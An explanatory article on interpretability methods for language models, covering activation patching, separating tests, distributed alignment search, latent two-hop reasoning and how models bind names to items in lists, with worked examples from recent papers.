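# Switching between internal routes to the same answer in neural networks, and what matching answers can show about reasoning

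## How two computations can give one answer, and how interventions tell them apart

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and quite different steps can produce the same output. Suppose two language models, networks that continue a text, are given the question "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" and both answer "Paris". One might get from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. The other might use a stored association between the tower and the city it stands in, without using the country. A route is a chain of internal computation that leads from a given input to the output. In the first model's route, France is an intermediate variable, a value that the model computes on the way to the answer. A single model can also have both routes and use them together.

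A well-chosen question can rule out some computations. Asked for the capital of the country where the Leaning Tower of Pisa stands, a model that only recalls a landmark's city would answer "Pisa", while a model that first identifies the country would answer "Rome". But a model that had memorised the right capital for each famous landmark would also answer "Rome". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations. To find out which computation a model uses, researchers change something inside it while it runs and see what happens to the answer.

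### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, that is, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the vectors, so the vector at a position works as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. If h is the residual stream that enters a layer, the layer computes

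h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step.) The residual stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of everything that earlier components wrote into it. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one out, or put another in its place, and leave the rest standing.

Attn stands for a group of attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one by computing a weight for each earlier position and adding a weighted mixture of the information there. The MLP is a small network inside the layer that works on one position at a time. Researchers have traced much factual recall to MLPs. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits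 have a higher probability of coming next. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer token minus that of another, such as "Paris" minus "Rome".

In the Eiffel Tower question, the landmark's name appears at early positions and the model produces the answer at the last one, so attention heads have to move information between them. That information could be the country, the city or just the landmark's identity. The candidate routes differ in which of these the heads move and in what later layers do with it.

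### Why a readable value may go unused

An obvious first test is to look for France in the model's internal states. The logit lens does this by applying the unembedding matrix W to the residual stream state h at a middle layer, as though the computation stopped there, which gives the token scores Wh. If "France" ranks near the top, the state contains something that points to France. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from internal states, to predict the country. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the country can be read from the state.

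Neither result shows that the model uses the country. The mention of the Eiffel Tower may bring up France along with iron, tourists and Paris, and the later layers may use only Paris. As Barez and colleagues point out, a state can hold information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. The probe may also have detected a property that is only correlated with the country, or have learned more than the state contains in any useful sense. To guard against an overly powerful probe, researchers can train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. This doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

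Failing to read a value is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Middle layers may store information in a different format from the one the unembedding matrix decodes, so the logit lens can miss a country that the model uses.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same gap in work on refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline some requests. If activations at a layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. To conclude that the layer computes refusal, the researcher needs an intervention.

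### Removing, replacing and adding

Ablation, the crudest intervention, removes a component or a single direction in the residual stream so that researchers can check how the output changes. They can set a component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. To remove a direction w from a state h, they subtract the part of h that lies along w, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. If the answer changes, it depended on something they removed.

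A changed answer doesn't show which information the model needed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's states encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Zeroing a state can remove all of this information at once. In the Eiffel Tower case, an ablation at the landmark's name would probably ruin the answer on either route, since both start there. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because another route may have supplied it or other components may have compensated for the ablated one (self-repair). Zeroing may also push the model into a state that no ordinary text produces, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

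In activation patching, sometimes called an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on one input, the donor, and save an internal state. They then run the model on another input, the recipient, replace the corresponding state with the saved one, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The choice of donor determines what the experiment tests. With "The Louvre is in" as donor and "The Colosseum is in" as recipient, only the landmark differs, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" suggests that the patched state carries the landmark or what the model recalls about it. If the donor were instead an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the experiment would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt. With two prompts ending in "the city of" and "the country of", it would locate what determines which fact the model recalls.

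Patching does not reveal what the donor and recipient share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking which country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses components that indicate in both prompts that the answer should be a country.

The direction of the patch also matters. If copying a state from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't brings the right answer back, the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour in that setting. If copying a state from the failing run into the working one loses the answer, the state it replaced was necessary. These two tests can disagree, and for models with two routes they often should. Suppose going through France and recalling Paris directly are each enough to produce "Paris". Spoiling the country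 state alone then changes nothing, because recall still delivers the answer, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the country plays no part. Yet restoring the country in a run where both routes carry wrong values would bring "Paris" back. By contrast, when a computation needs two inputs together, such as the country and the request for a capital, spoiling either one breaks the answer, but if both are spoiled, restoring only one does not repair it.

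How researchers score a patch can also change what they find. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference in most exploratory work because it registers partial effects, whereas the top answer may stay the same until a patch crosses some threshold. Probabilities can distort the size of an effect, since adding 2 to a logit can raise an answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. But the logit difference can mislead too, because a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's score and so look like progress towards the right one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared metrics and ways of corrupting the input, and found that different choices could lead to different conclusions about the model. They also found tentative signs that some kinds of corruption push models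 out of their normal range.

Steering changes the state from h to h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. A common way to get v is to take the average state over examples with the desired behaviour and subtract the average over examples without it. If adding such a vector makes a model refuse more often, the direction influences refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding that it is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to get round refusal. The result would be similarly ambiguous if steering pushed the model towards "Rome" in the Eiffel Tower question. The vector might change the country that later layers look up, or it might raise the scores of Italian words generally, including "Rome".

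### The separating test

Patching can be ambiguous in the same way, because a state late in the network contains the results of everything before it. Suppose a researcher asks the model for the capital of the country where the Colosseum is, saves the state thought to hold the country, and patches it into the same question about the Eiffel Tower. The answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". The model may have received Italy from the patch and looked up its capital. But the saved state comes from a run that also produced "Rome", so it may already have held that answer, and the later layers may only have passed it on.

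Changing the donor question removes the ambiguity. The donor question becomes "Which language do people speak in the Colosseum's country?", while the recipient question is still "What is the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country?" If the patched state has no effect, the model outputs "Paris". If the model passes on the donor's answer, it outputs "Italian", which is a wrong answer to the recipient question. If it combines the country from the patch with the request for a capital from the recipient, it outputs "Rome".

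| What the model does with the patched state | Answer when the donor asks for the capital | Answer when the donor asks for the language |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Paris | Paris |
| Passes on the donor's answer | Rome | Italian |
| Computes with the donor's country | Rome | Rome |

A separating test is a patch designed so that each candidate route would produce a different answer. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, use this test to find out what one module of a network does with a message from another. They include only cases in which the three predicted answers all differ, and they select these cases using the facts in the inputs, not the model's output. They credit earlier work, including *Look Before You Leap* by Variengien and Winsor (2023), which replaced the residual stream at the last token position of one input (the recipient) with its value from another (the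 donor). Components before the chosen layer then have the values they take on the donor, while components after it receive a mixture of donor and recipient.

"Rome" is strong evidence here because it answers neither unpatched question. The model produces it only by combining information from the donor and the recipient. However, the test distinguishes only between the routes its designer considered. The Colosseum is in Rome, so the patched state might carry the landmark's identity instead of its country, and later layers might then recall the city directly. Replacing the Colosseum with the Leaning Tower of Pisa would help, because recalling the landmark's city would then give "Pisa", while using its country would still give "Rome". A memorised link from each landmark to its national capital would also still give "Rome". A researcher could rule out that link by using a donor that names Italy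 but no landmark.

If a model has both routes and the patch reaches only one, the patched country raises the logit for "Rome" while recall from the Eiffel Tower still raises the logit for "Paris". The difference between the two logits then roughly indicates the relative strength of the routes under the patch. Their relative strength may be different in an ordinary run, because a patch can also activate a route that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

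### Scoring a hypothesis, and searching for where it fits

A single patch can produce the predicted answer by chance, so researchers test a hypothesis on many inputs. They write down the algorithm they think the model follows, make the same replacement in the algorithm and in the model, and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the two outputs match.

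A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, holds the third separately, and then adds the third to the sum. On the recipient input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the answer is 9. On the donor input 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the answer is 15. Replacing the recipient's 4 with the donor's 9 should give 9 + 5 = 14. If patching some internal state makes the network output 14, that is some evidence that the state holds the sum of the first two numbers. The test also distinguishes this result from two others, because the network would output 9 if it ignored the patch and 15 if it passed on the donor's answer.

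Researchers also use the comparison to rank methods for finding variables inside models. In the benchmark behind *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a method succeeds when intervening on the chosen part of the model has the same effect as intervening on the variable in the algorithm.

The score depends on which donor prompts are used. If every donor prompt in the Eiffel Tower experiment asked for a capital, a model that only passed on the donor's answer would still score 100 percent on the hypothesis that it looks up the capital of a patched country. A high score supports that hypothesis only when the rival routes would produce different answers.

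A low score, for its part, may mean only that the researcher patched the wrong thing, since networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and should output "true" only if both are true. Its two hidden values are

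H₁ = cos 20° · x₁ − sin 20° · x₂

H₂ = sin 20° · x₁ + cos 20° · x₂

and it outputs "true" when H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is above zero. It gets all four possible inputs right. Now take "false, true" as the recipient and "true, true" as the donor, and suppose that H₁ stores the first input. Patching H₁ should turn the recipient into "true, true" and the output into "true". In fact H₁ becomes 0.60, H₂ stays at 0.94, and the total is −0.26, so the network still says "false". Its answers are perfect and it fails the interchange test. But H₁ and H₂ are just the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotate them back, patch the first coordinate and rotate forward again, and the total comes to 0.08: "true", as the algorithm predicts.

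Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. Researchers pick a state, a hypothesised algorithm and the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy. The patched state is then

h* = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_recipient + P₁Rh_donor)

where R is the rotation, P₁ keeps the dimensions assigned to the variable and P₀ keeps all the others. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains networks, changes R until the patched outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The network itself stays frozen throughout.

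Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. One algorithm for this task works out each pair's equality first. Another carries the identity of the first object forward and leaves all the comparing to the end. The network's answers were perfect, as either algorithm's would be, so they didn't show which one it used. Under DAS, the algorithm with both equalities reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00, while the one with the first object's identity never got above 0.55, where chance is about 0.50. A search restricted to groups of neurons, without rotation, reached only 0.60 for the two equalities. An algorithm that computes only the left pair's equality also scored up to 0.99 under DAS, as expected if the network computes both, so a high score does not single out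 one description.

DAS trains its search to make the hypothesis succeed, so some of the success may come from the search itself. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the same task. DAS failed in small networks, but interchange accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They take the failure in small networks as a sign that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, but the result in wide networks is still a reason for caution. The scores for the trained network also come from the same data that the search used. Testing on new donor and recipient pairs, and comparing the results with those from a random network of the same size, would make such scores easier to trust.

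Even with a perfect score, we may not know what a variable contains. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS found a set of dimensions that behaved in every patch like the relation between the two words, for instance that "taxi" implies "car". But the researchers could split those dimensions almost perfectly into the identity of one word and the identity of the other. The model had stored both words but had not yet computed the relation between them. Likewise, a state that behaves like "Italy" in the Eiffel Tower question could hold "Colosseum" instead.

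## Two-hop questions answered with and without the intermediate step

A two-hop question chains two facts, like the one about the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country. Language models often fail such questions even though they answer each half correctly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three small models on 20 two-hop questions, including this one. The models answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly, but only 11 to 14 of the 20 two-hop questions, depending on the model and the wording. When they failed, they typically stopped halfway, for example by giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

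Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied how a model answers two-hop questions correctly. They found signs of a compositional route, which computes the intermediate step on the way to the answer, and a direct route, which does not. They write each task as g(f(x)), where f(x) is the intermediate step. In one task, x is a film, f(x) is its director and g(f(x)) is the director's birth year. In another, x is a word, f(x) is its antonym and g(f(x)) is the antonym's Spanish translation, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then "auténtico".

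The 18 tasks include finding the capital of a landmark's country, naming the chief executive of a product's maker, and arithmetic such as adding 100 and doubling. Each prompt gives ten solved examples and then a new input. It doesn't describe the task, because naming the two steps might make the model more likely to compute them. The tasks also exclude landmarks in their country's capital, such as the Eiffel Tower.

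### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues described the shortfall on combined questions in 2022 and named it the compositionality gap. If a model gets every single step right on H examples, and also gets the whole composition right on C of them, then

gap = 1 − C / H

Khandelwal and Pavlick worked mainly with Llama 3 (3B), a small open model from Meta. Its gap ranged from 20 to 100 percent depending on the task. Across tasks, the model's success rate on the individual steps had zero correlation with its success rate on the compositions.

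On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39 percent in the largest (405 billion), but it did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. Models that write out reasoning before they answer had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18 percent, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o.

The gap persists in much newer models when they have to answer immediately. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested large open models on two-hop questions for which the models had answered each single fact correctly. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron got only 37 to 64 percent right from memory. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, they got 100 percent. So these models can chain two facts internally, but they have difficulty when they must retrieve the facts from their weights.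 *Omanic* (2026) reports a similar ceiling of about 60 percent on multi-hop questions for which the model had answered every single step correctly.

### Questions that leave no room for a shortcut

A model may answer some questions correctly without chaining facts together. A film's encyclopedia page may mention the director's birth year, or one answer may be so common that guessing it often works. Researchers have therefore tried to build test sets that exclude such shortcuts. Detkov and colleagues drew their chains from the database Wikidata and discarded any in which two non-neighbouring entities were directly linked or an earlier entity's name contained a later one's.

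Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions that combine unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. For Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the prompt included filler text after the question, counting from 1 to 300; without it they got 17 and 46 percent. Some failures may come from not knowing a fact, so these scores aren't compositionality gaps. But hardly anyone will have written down which element matches Tesla's age at death, so a model that answers many such questions correctly probably computes the intermediate number.

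In a stricter test, described in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained models on facts about fictional people, which rules out any memorised link from the person to the final answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. That success is strong evidence, from outputs alone, that the models chained the facts internally. It doesn't show how a model answers an ordinary question, where a direct link may also exist.

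### Looking for the director

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) was the first large search for the intermediate step inside models, and its results were mixed. The team ran 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" through Llama 2 models. To test whether the models identify the singer, they replaced another song's title with "Superstition" and checked whether the logit-lens score for Stevie Wonder rose. At the best layer, it rose in 71 percent of cases in the smallest model and 78 percent in the largest, where chance is 50 percent. They then shifted the model's internal state in the direction that raises this score. If the model uses the singer to answer, this should make its prediction more like its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". That happened in 64 percent of cases in the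 smallest model and 61 percent in the largest. The largest model was therefore better than the smallest at identifying the singer, but not at using that information. Results also varied greatly by type of question, and Yang and colleagues warn that the route they tested may not be the one that mainly determines the answer.

Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens at every layer and token position of the new input. They scored each variable by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it is the top token and 1/2 if it is second. They kept only examples in which the model got each step and the composition right, which left 12 tasks with at least ten examples each.

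In the antonym task, the English antonym appears clearly in the middle of the network, before the Spanish word does. In the film task, the birth year appears with no sign of the director at any layer, although the answers are just as correct. Even two tasks that differ only in whether the model adds 10 or 100 before doubling give different patterns.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how compositional a single run is by the highest reciprocal rank that an intermediate reaches at any layer. For 82 percent of examples, this was either below 0.1, meaning the intermediate never entered the top ten, or at least 0.5, meaning it reached the top two. The scale exaggerates this apparent split into two routes, because only ranks 3 to 10 fall between the extremes, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

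The measure is only weakly related to accuracy. Across tasks, a linear fit on the measure accounts for 22 percent of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22), and in four other models r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Intermediates also appear in runs that end in a wrong answer. They look weaker in those runs when tasks are pooled, but Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute this mostly to an uneven mix of tasks, since many individual tasks show clear intermediates in their failures.

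A second readout method, called a patchscope, gave broadly the same division between tasks. Researchers insert the state into a separate prompt of repeated tokens, and the model's later layers decode it. Both methods can still miss an intermediate, for instance one whose first token isn't informative.

On longer questions, the final answer can become readable before the first intermediate answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used a patchscope on questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 (8B), the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4 on average, while the first intermediate became readable at the subject between layers 5 and 6. They saw no such reversal on two-hop questions. The reversal is hard to reconcile with strict step-by-step computation, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall several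 related facts in parallel, from which later attention heads select.

### When one offset leads from input to answer

Why would a model skip the director but not the antonym? Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the reason in the vectors at the two ends of the network. Each input token enters the residual stream as a vector e(x), its embedding. Each possible answer y has a vector u(y) in the unembedding matrix, and the answer gets a high score when the final state points along it. Suppose that in some task the same offset t leads from every input to its answer:

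u(y) ≈ e(x) + t

Because layers add to the residual stream, a model could in principle solve this task by adding t, without computing f(x). Older word-embedding models have similar offsets, where roughly the same vector leads from many countries to their capitals.

To measure how well a task fits this description, they estimated t from 100 examples by least squares, which for a pure offset means averaging u(y) − e(x). For inputs with several tokens they averaged the embeddings, and for answers they used only the first token. On the remaining examples they compared e(x) + t with u(y) by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This gave each task a geometry score, which they compared with the task's average on the compositionality measure. Tasks where the offset fitted better showed a weaker trace of an intermediate, with r² = 0.65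 across the 12 tasks. In the four other models r² was between 0.61 and 0.75.

This is a correlation over a dozen tasks, and it doesn't show that the model adds an offset. An offset can also produce a high cosine similarity without picking out the right answer. If the vectors for different years resemble one another, an offset that lands near all of them will score well for every film without identifying the film's year. The model would still need information specific to the film, which could include its director. The result also depends on the readout, because r² fell to 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick measured compositionality with the patchscope. An offset fitted to the second step alone, from director to year, predicted the traces nearly as well as one fitted to the whole task (r² = 0.51), while one fitted to the first step predicted almost nothing (0.02).

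They suggest that training gives some mappings a good direct representation, which the model then uses as a single step, and that the model composes steps when it has no such mapping. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require changing the geometry of the representations and checking whether the route changes too.

### What patching adds to the readouts

In an appendix, Khandelwal and Pavlick used activation patching to test whether the visible intermediates affect the answer. They paired tasks that share a step, such as antonym-to-Spanish and antonym-to-German. For example, the recipient run might translate the antonym of "bogus" into Spanish, while the donor run translates "practical", the antonym of "philosophical", into German. They took the donor's state from the layer and position where the intermediate ranked highest and patched it into layer 18 of the recipient run.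 The table shows the results of this separating test, averaged over many examples from the antonym tasks.

| What the model takes from the patched state | Answer this favours | Average change in that answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | auténtico | −0.95 |
| The antonym | práctico | +0.20 |
| The target language | authentisch | −0.40 |
| The donor's answer, or the antonym and the language together | praktisch | +0.24 |

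The increase for "práctico" matters most, because that word can rise only if the model combines the donor's antonym with the recipient's language. So the antonym in the patched state has a causal effect, but a modest one. The original answer lost almost five times as much as "práctico" gained. The donor's own answer gained slightly more than "práctico" did, so the patch also carried the German word or an instruction to translate into German.

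Support for the wider claim is weaker. Effects were smaller in the product tasks, and in the arithmetic pair the patch mainly raised the donor's answer. Effects were also smaller for recipients without a visible intermediate, which would fit those runs taking a direct route. But Khandelwal and Pavlick patched them at the location typical of runs with a visible intermediate, which may have been the wrong place. The film task has no partner that shares the director step, so this design could not test whether the model skips that step. The skip is still inferred from the failure to find a representation of the director.

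Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested whether models can complete the second step when given the intermediate. In a question about the head of state of someone's country, Shi replaced the model's state at the phrase that stands for the country with its state at the last token of "This is about Japan". The donor sentence mentions neither the person nor a head of state, so the patch is unlikely to carry a ready-made answer. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave the answer that fits the patched entity in 57 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 43 to 51 percent correct on the original questions in the same format. Patches failed when applied after the middle layers. These models can evidently carry out the second step from a supplied intermediate, and researchers have made similar swaps of unspoken intermediates in Anthropic's Claude. Shi's patching results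 don't show how often the models produce a usable intermediate themselves.

### Whether the compositional route generalises better

One would expect a model that looks up the director and then the director's birth year to handle a new film as soon as it learned who directed it, while a stored link from film to year would not help. Khandelwal and Pavlick share this intuition but say they did not test it.

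Later experiments suggest that a model's answer to a two-hop question depends on where in the network a fact is available. Shi fine-tuned models on new facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models repeated the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time, but correctly answered only about 30 percent of the two-hop questions that depended on them. In one of the models, the internal state at the phrase for the person's country was still closer to the old country than the new one in 62 percent of the questions. Fine-tuning had changed the model's answer about the person's country but not the input to the second step. When Shi added a training term that pulled this state towards the model's own state for "Japan", accuracy on the two-hop questions rose to between 62 and 71 percent.

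Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up entities and relations. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts as parts of two-hop questions. The model eventually answered new combinations of facts correctly if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

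Their explanation is that when a question needs only one fact, the lower layers retrieve it and the upper layers only turn the result into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate. By then the computation has passed the layers that could look up the second fact, and the upper layers never learned to do so. Zhang and colleagues checked this by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the same lookup was available twice. The model then generalised to all the combinations. In this setting, a compositional route generalises only if the model has stored the second fact in layers that run after the intermediate is found.

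### Decodable quantities that the output does not use

Arithmetic gives a sharp test of whether a model uses the intermediates that a probe can read, because researchers can write down in advance which ones to look for. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

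y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and mod B takes the remainder after division by B. For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, the steps are 7² = 49, then 500/49 ≈ 10.2, then 10, and finally the remainder 3. The models got 99.83 percent of held-out cases right.

At the token that gives D, a linear probe could predict Bᴰ almost perfectly, and the quotient N/Bᴰ with R² = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. These results suggest that the models follow these steps, but some of the quantities were nearly as easy to decode before any training, because random layers already mix the inputs in ways that let a probe recover a good deal of information.

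Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from the D token. At every layer, they replaced what the attention heads read there with the corresponding vectors from a donor that differed in only one of the three inputs. If the heads picked up the quotient, a donor with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but no answers changed. With a different D, 99.84 percent of the answers switched to the donor's. The token's state contains the quotient, but the output positions take only the digit position from it.

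A search for the attention links that matter supported this. A sparse set of them kept 93 percent accuracy, and in that set N, B and D travel to the output positions along mostly separate paths and combine there. Darade and Thorat show that the answer doesn't depend on the quotient the probe found. The model may still compute a quotient at the output positions, which they did not analyze.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar split in models that predict which bracket closes next. A probe could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the direction it used had almost no effect. Blocking the attention link from the closing position to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, whereas blocking a random link lowered it by about 1 point. But interventions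 on the vectors that set the attention weights suggested that the depth information helps direct that link.

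## Three ways a model finds the right name in a list

Two-hop questions draw on facts that a model stored during training. Models also have several routes to an answer when the prompt contains every fact they need. To say who loves pie after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model must keep track of which name goes with which food. Researchers call this binding. Until 2025, the prevailing view was that models bind by order, working out that pie belongs to the second pair and then retrieving the second name. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that models combine order with two other kinds of information, in proportions that depend on the answer's position in the list.

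### Position, word and pointer

They describe each mechanism as a small algorithm with a single intermediate variable. In the positional mechanism, the variable is the number of the group that contains the word in the question. For "Who loves pie?", pie is in the second group, so the variable is 2 and the algorithm returns that group's name, Ann.

In the lexical mechanism, the variable is the word "pie" itself. The algorithm finds the group that contains that word, wherever the group is in the list, and returns the name from it, which is again Ann.

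In the reflexive mechanism, the variable is a pointer to the answer. An earlier step uses "pie" to find a pointer to Ann, and the algorithm follows that pointer to where "Ann" occurs in the text. If "Ann" does not occur in the text, the algorithm returns nothing.

All three methods return Ann, and they agree on every list in which each name and each food occurs once. As long as they run without error, no set of ordinary questions can distinguish them.

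Attention heads in these models can only copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is why the reflexive mechanism takes a seemingly roundabout route. For the question "What does Ann love?", the model can use a lexical search. The word "pie" comes after "Ann", so the model can mark the state at "pie" as belonging to Ann and later search for a food with that mark. For "Who loves pie?", a lexical search would require a name marked with "pie", but "Ann" comes before "pie", so the state at "Ann" cannot contain anything about "pie". The model can instead store a pointer to Ann at "pie". When "pie" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the first "pie" and follows it back to "Ann".

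Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this account by blocking attention between chosen tokens. For questions about the first item in a group, they blocked attention from the question's word to its earlier occurrence and the token just after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 percent. For questions that favour the lexical mechanism, they blocked attention from the question's word to every item in the list, at every layer, and accuracy was still 90 percent. These results fit the definitions, since the word is already in the question but the pointer has to come from the list.

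### One patch, four possible answers

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts for a separating test, in which each mechanism predicts a different answer. One pair looks like this:

| Group | Recipient | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
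| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They save the residual stream at the donor's last token, where the model is about to answer, and patch it into the same position in the recipient. The recipient's list doesn't change, so the patch affects only what the model looks for in it. If the patch has no effect, the model answers "tea".

In the donor, Ann is in the second group. If the patched state carries this position, the model retrieves the food in the recipient's second group and answers "jam". If the state carries the word "Ann", the model finds Ann in the recipient's first group and answers "ale". If the state carries a pointer to the donor's answer, "pie", the model finds that word in the recipient's third group, where it belongs to Pete, and answers "pie".

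"Jam" and "ale" are strong evidence because they answer neither of the original questions. "Pie" is weaker evidence because it is also the donor's own answer.

The experiments used lists of 3 to 20 groups. The ten tasks involved things like people performing kinds of music on instruments, objects in boxes, and entries in a Python dictionary. In nine of the tasks, each group had three items, and the question gave two of them and asked for the third. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did the box and music tasks, but only two of the smaller ones, Gemma 2 (2B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B), did all ten.

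The effect of a patch depends on its layer. In Gemma 2 (2B), the information the model uses to find the answer gathers at the last token in layers 16 to 18. One layer later, the model has begun to retrieve the answer, and a patch there mostly copies the donor's answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore patched each model at the last layer before retrieval, which differed between models but was the same for every task.

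### Position works at the ends of the list

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the patched position was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it predicted only about 20 percent of the answers. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others, and their relative strength depended on which item in the group the question asked for. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer was the first item and the lexical mechanism when it was the last, as one would expect if attention only covers earlier text. When the answer was the middle item, both contributed.

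Some answers matched none of the three predictions. Most of these came from groups near the patched position, so a model patched with position 10 might give the item from group 9 or 12. The figure of 20 percent counts only exact matches, so it understates the influence of position. In the middle of the list, position still narrows the choice to nearby groups, but it doesn't reliably pick out one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same imprecision when they trained probes to read the group number from the model's internal states. The probes easily separated the first and last groups but often confused the middle ones, more so in longer lists.

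Longer lists also make longer prompts, which might have caused the blur. To check, the researchers padded the shorter lists with sentences that mention nobody until every prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. The results changed little, so the number of groups mattered more than the length of the text. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except at the first group. They suggest this could help explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long documents.

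### How the three signals combine

A patch can point each of the three mechanisms at any group. In one series of patches, Gur-Arieh and colleagues pointed the positional signal at group 6 and the reflexive signal at group 14, and moved the lexical signal along the list. The logits had a sharp peak at the lexical group, another at the reflexive group, and a broad hump around group 6.

The signals also affected one another. When the lexical signal was close to the positional one, the lexical peak grew and the positional hump shrank. When these two signals were far apart, neither changed the other. The lexical peak shrank when the lexical signal was close to the reflexive one.

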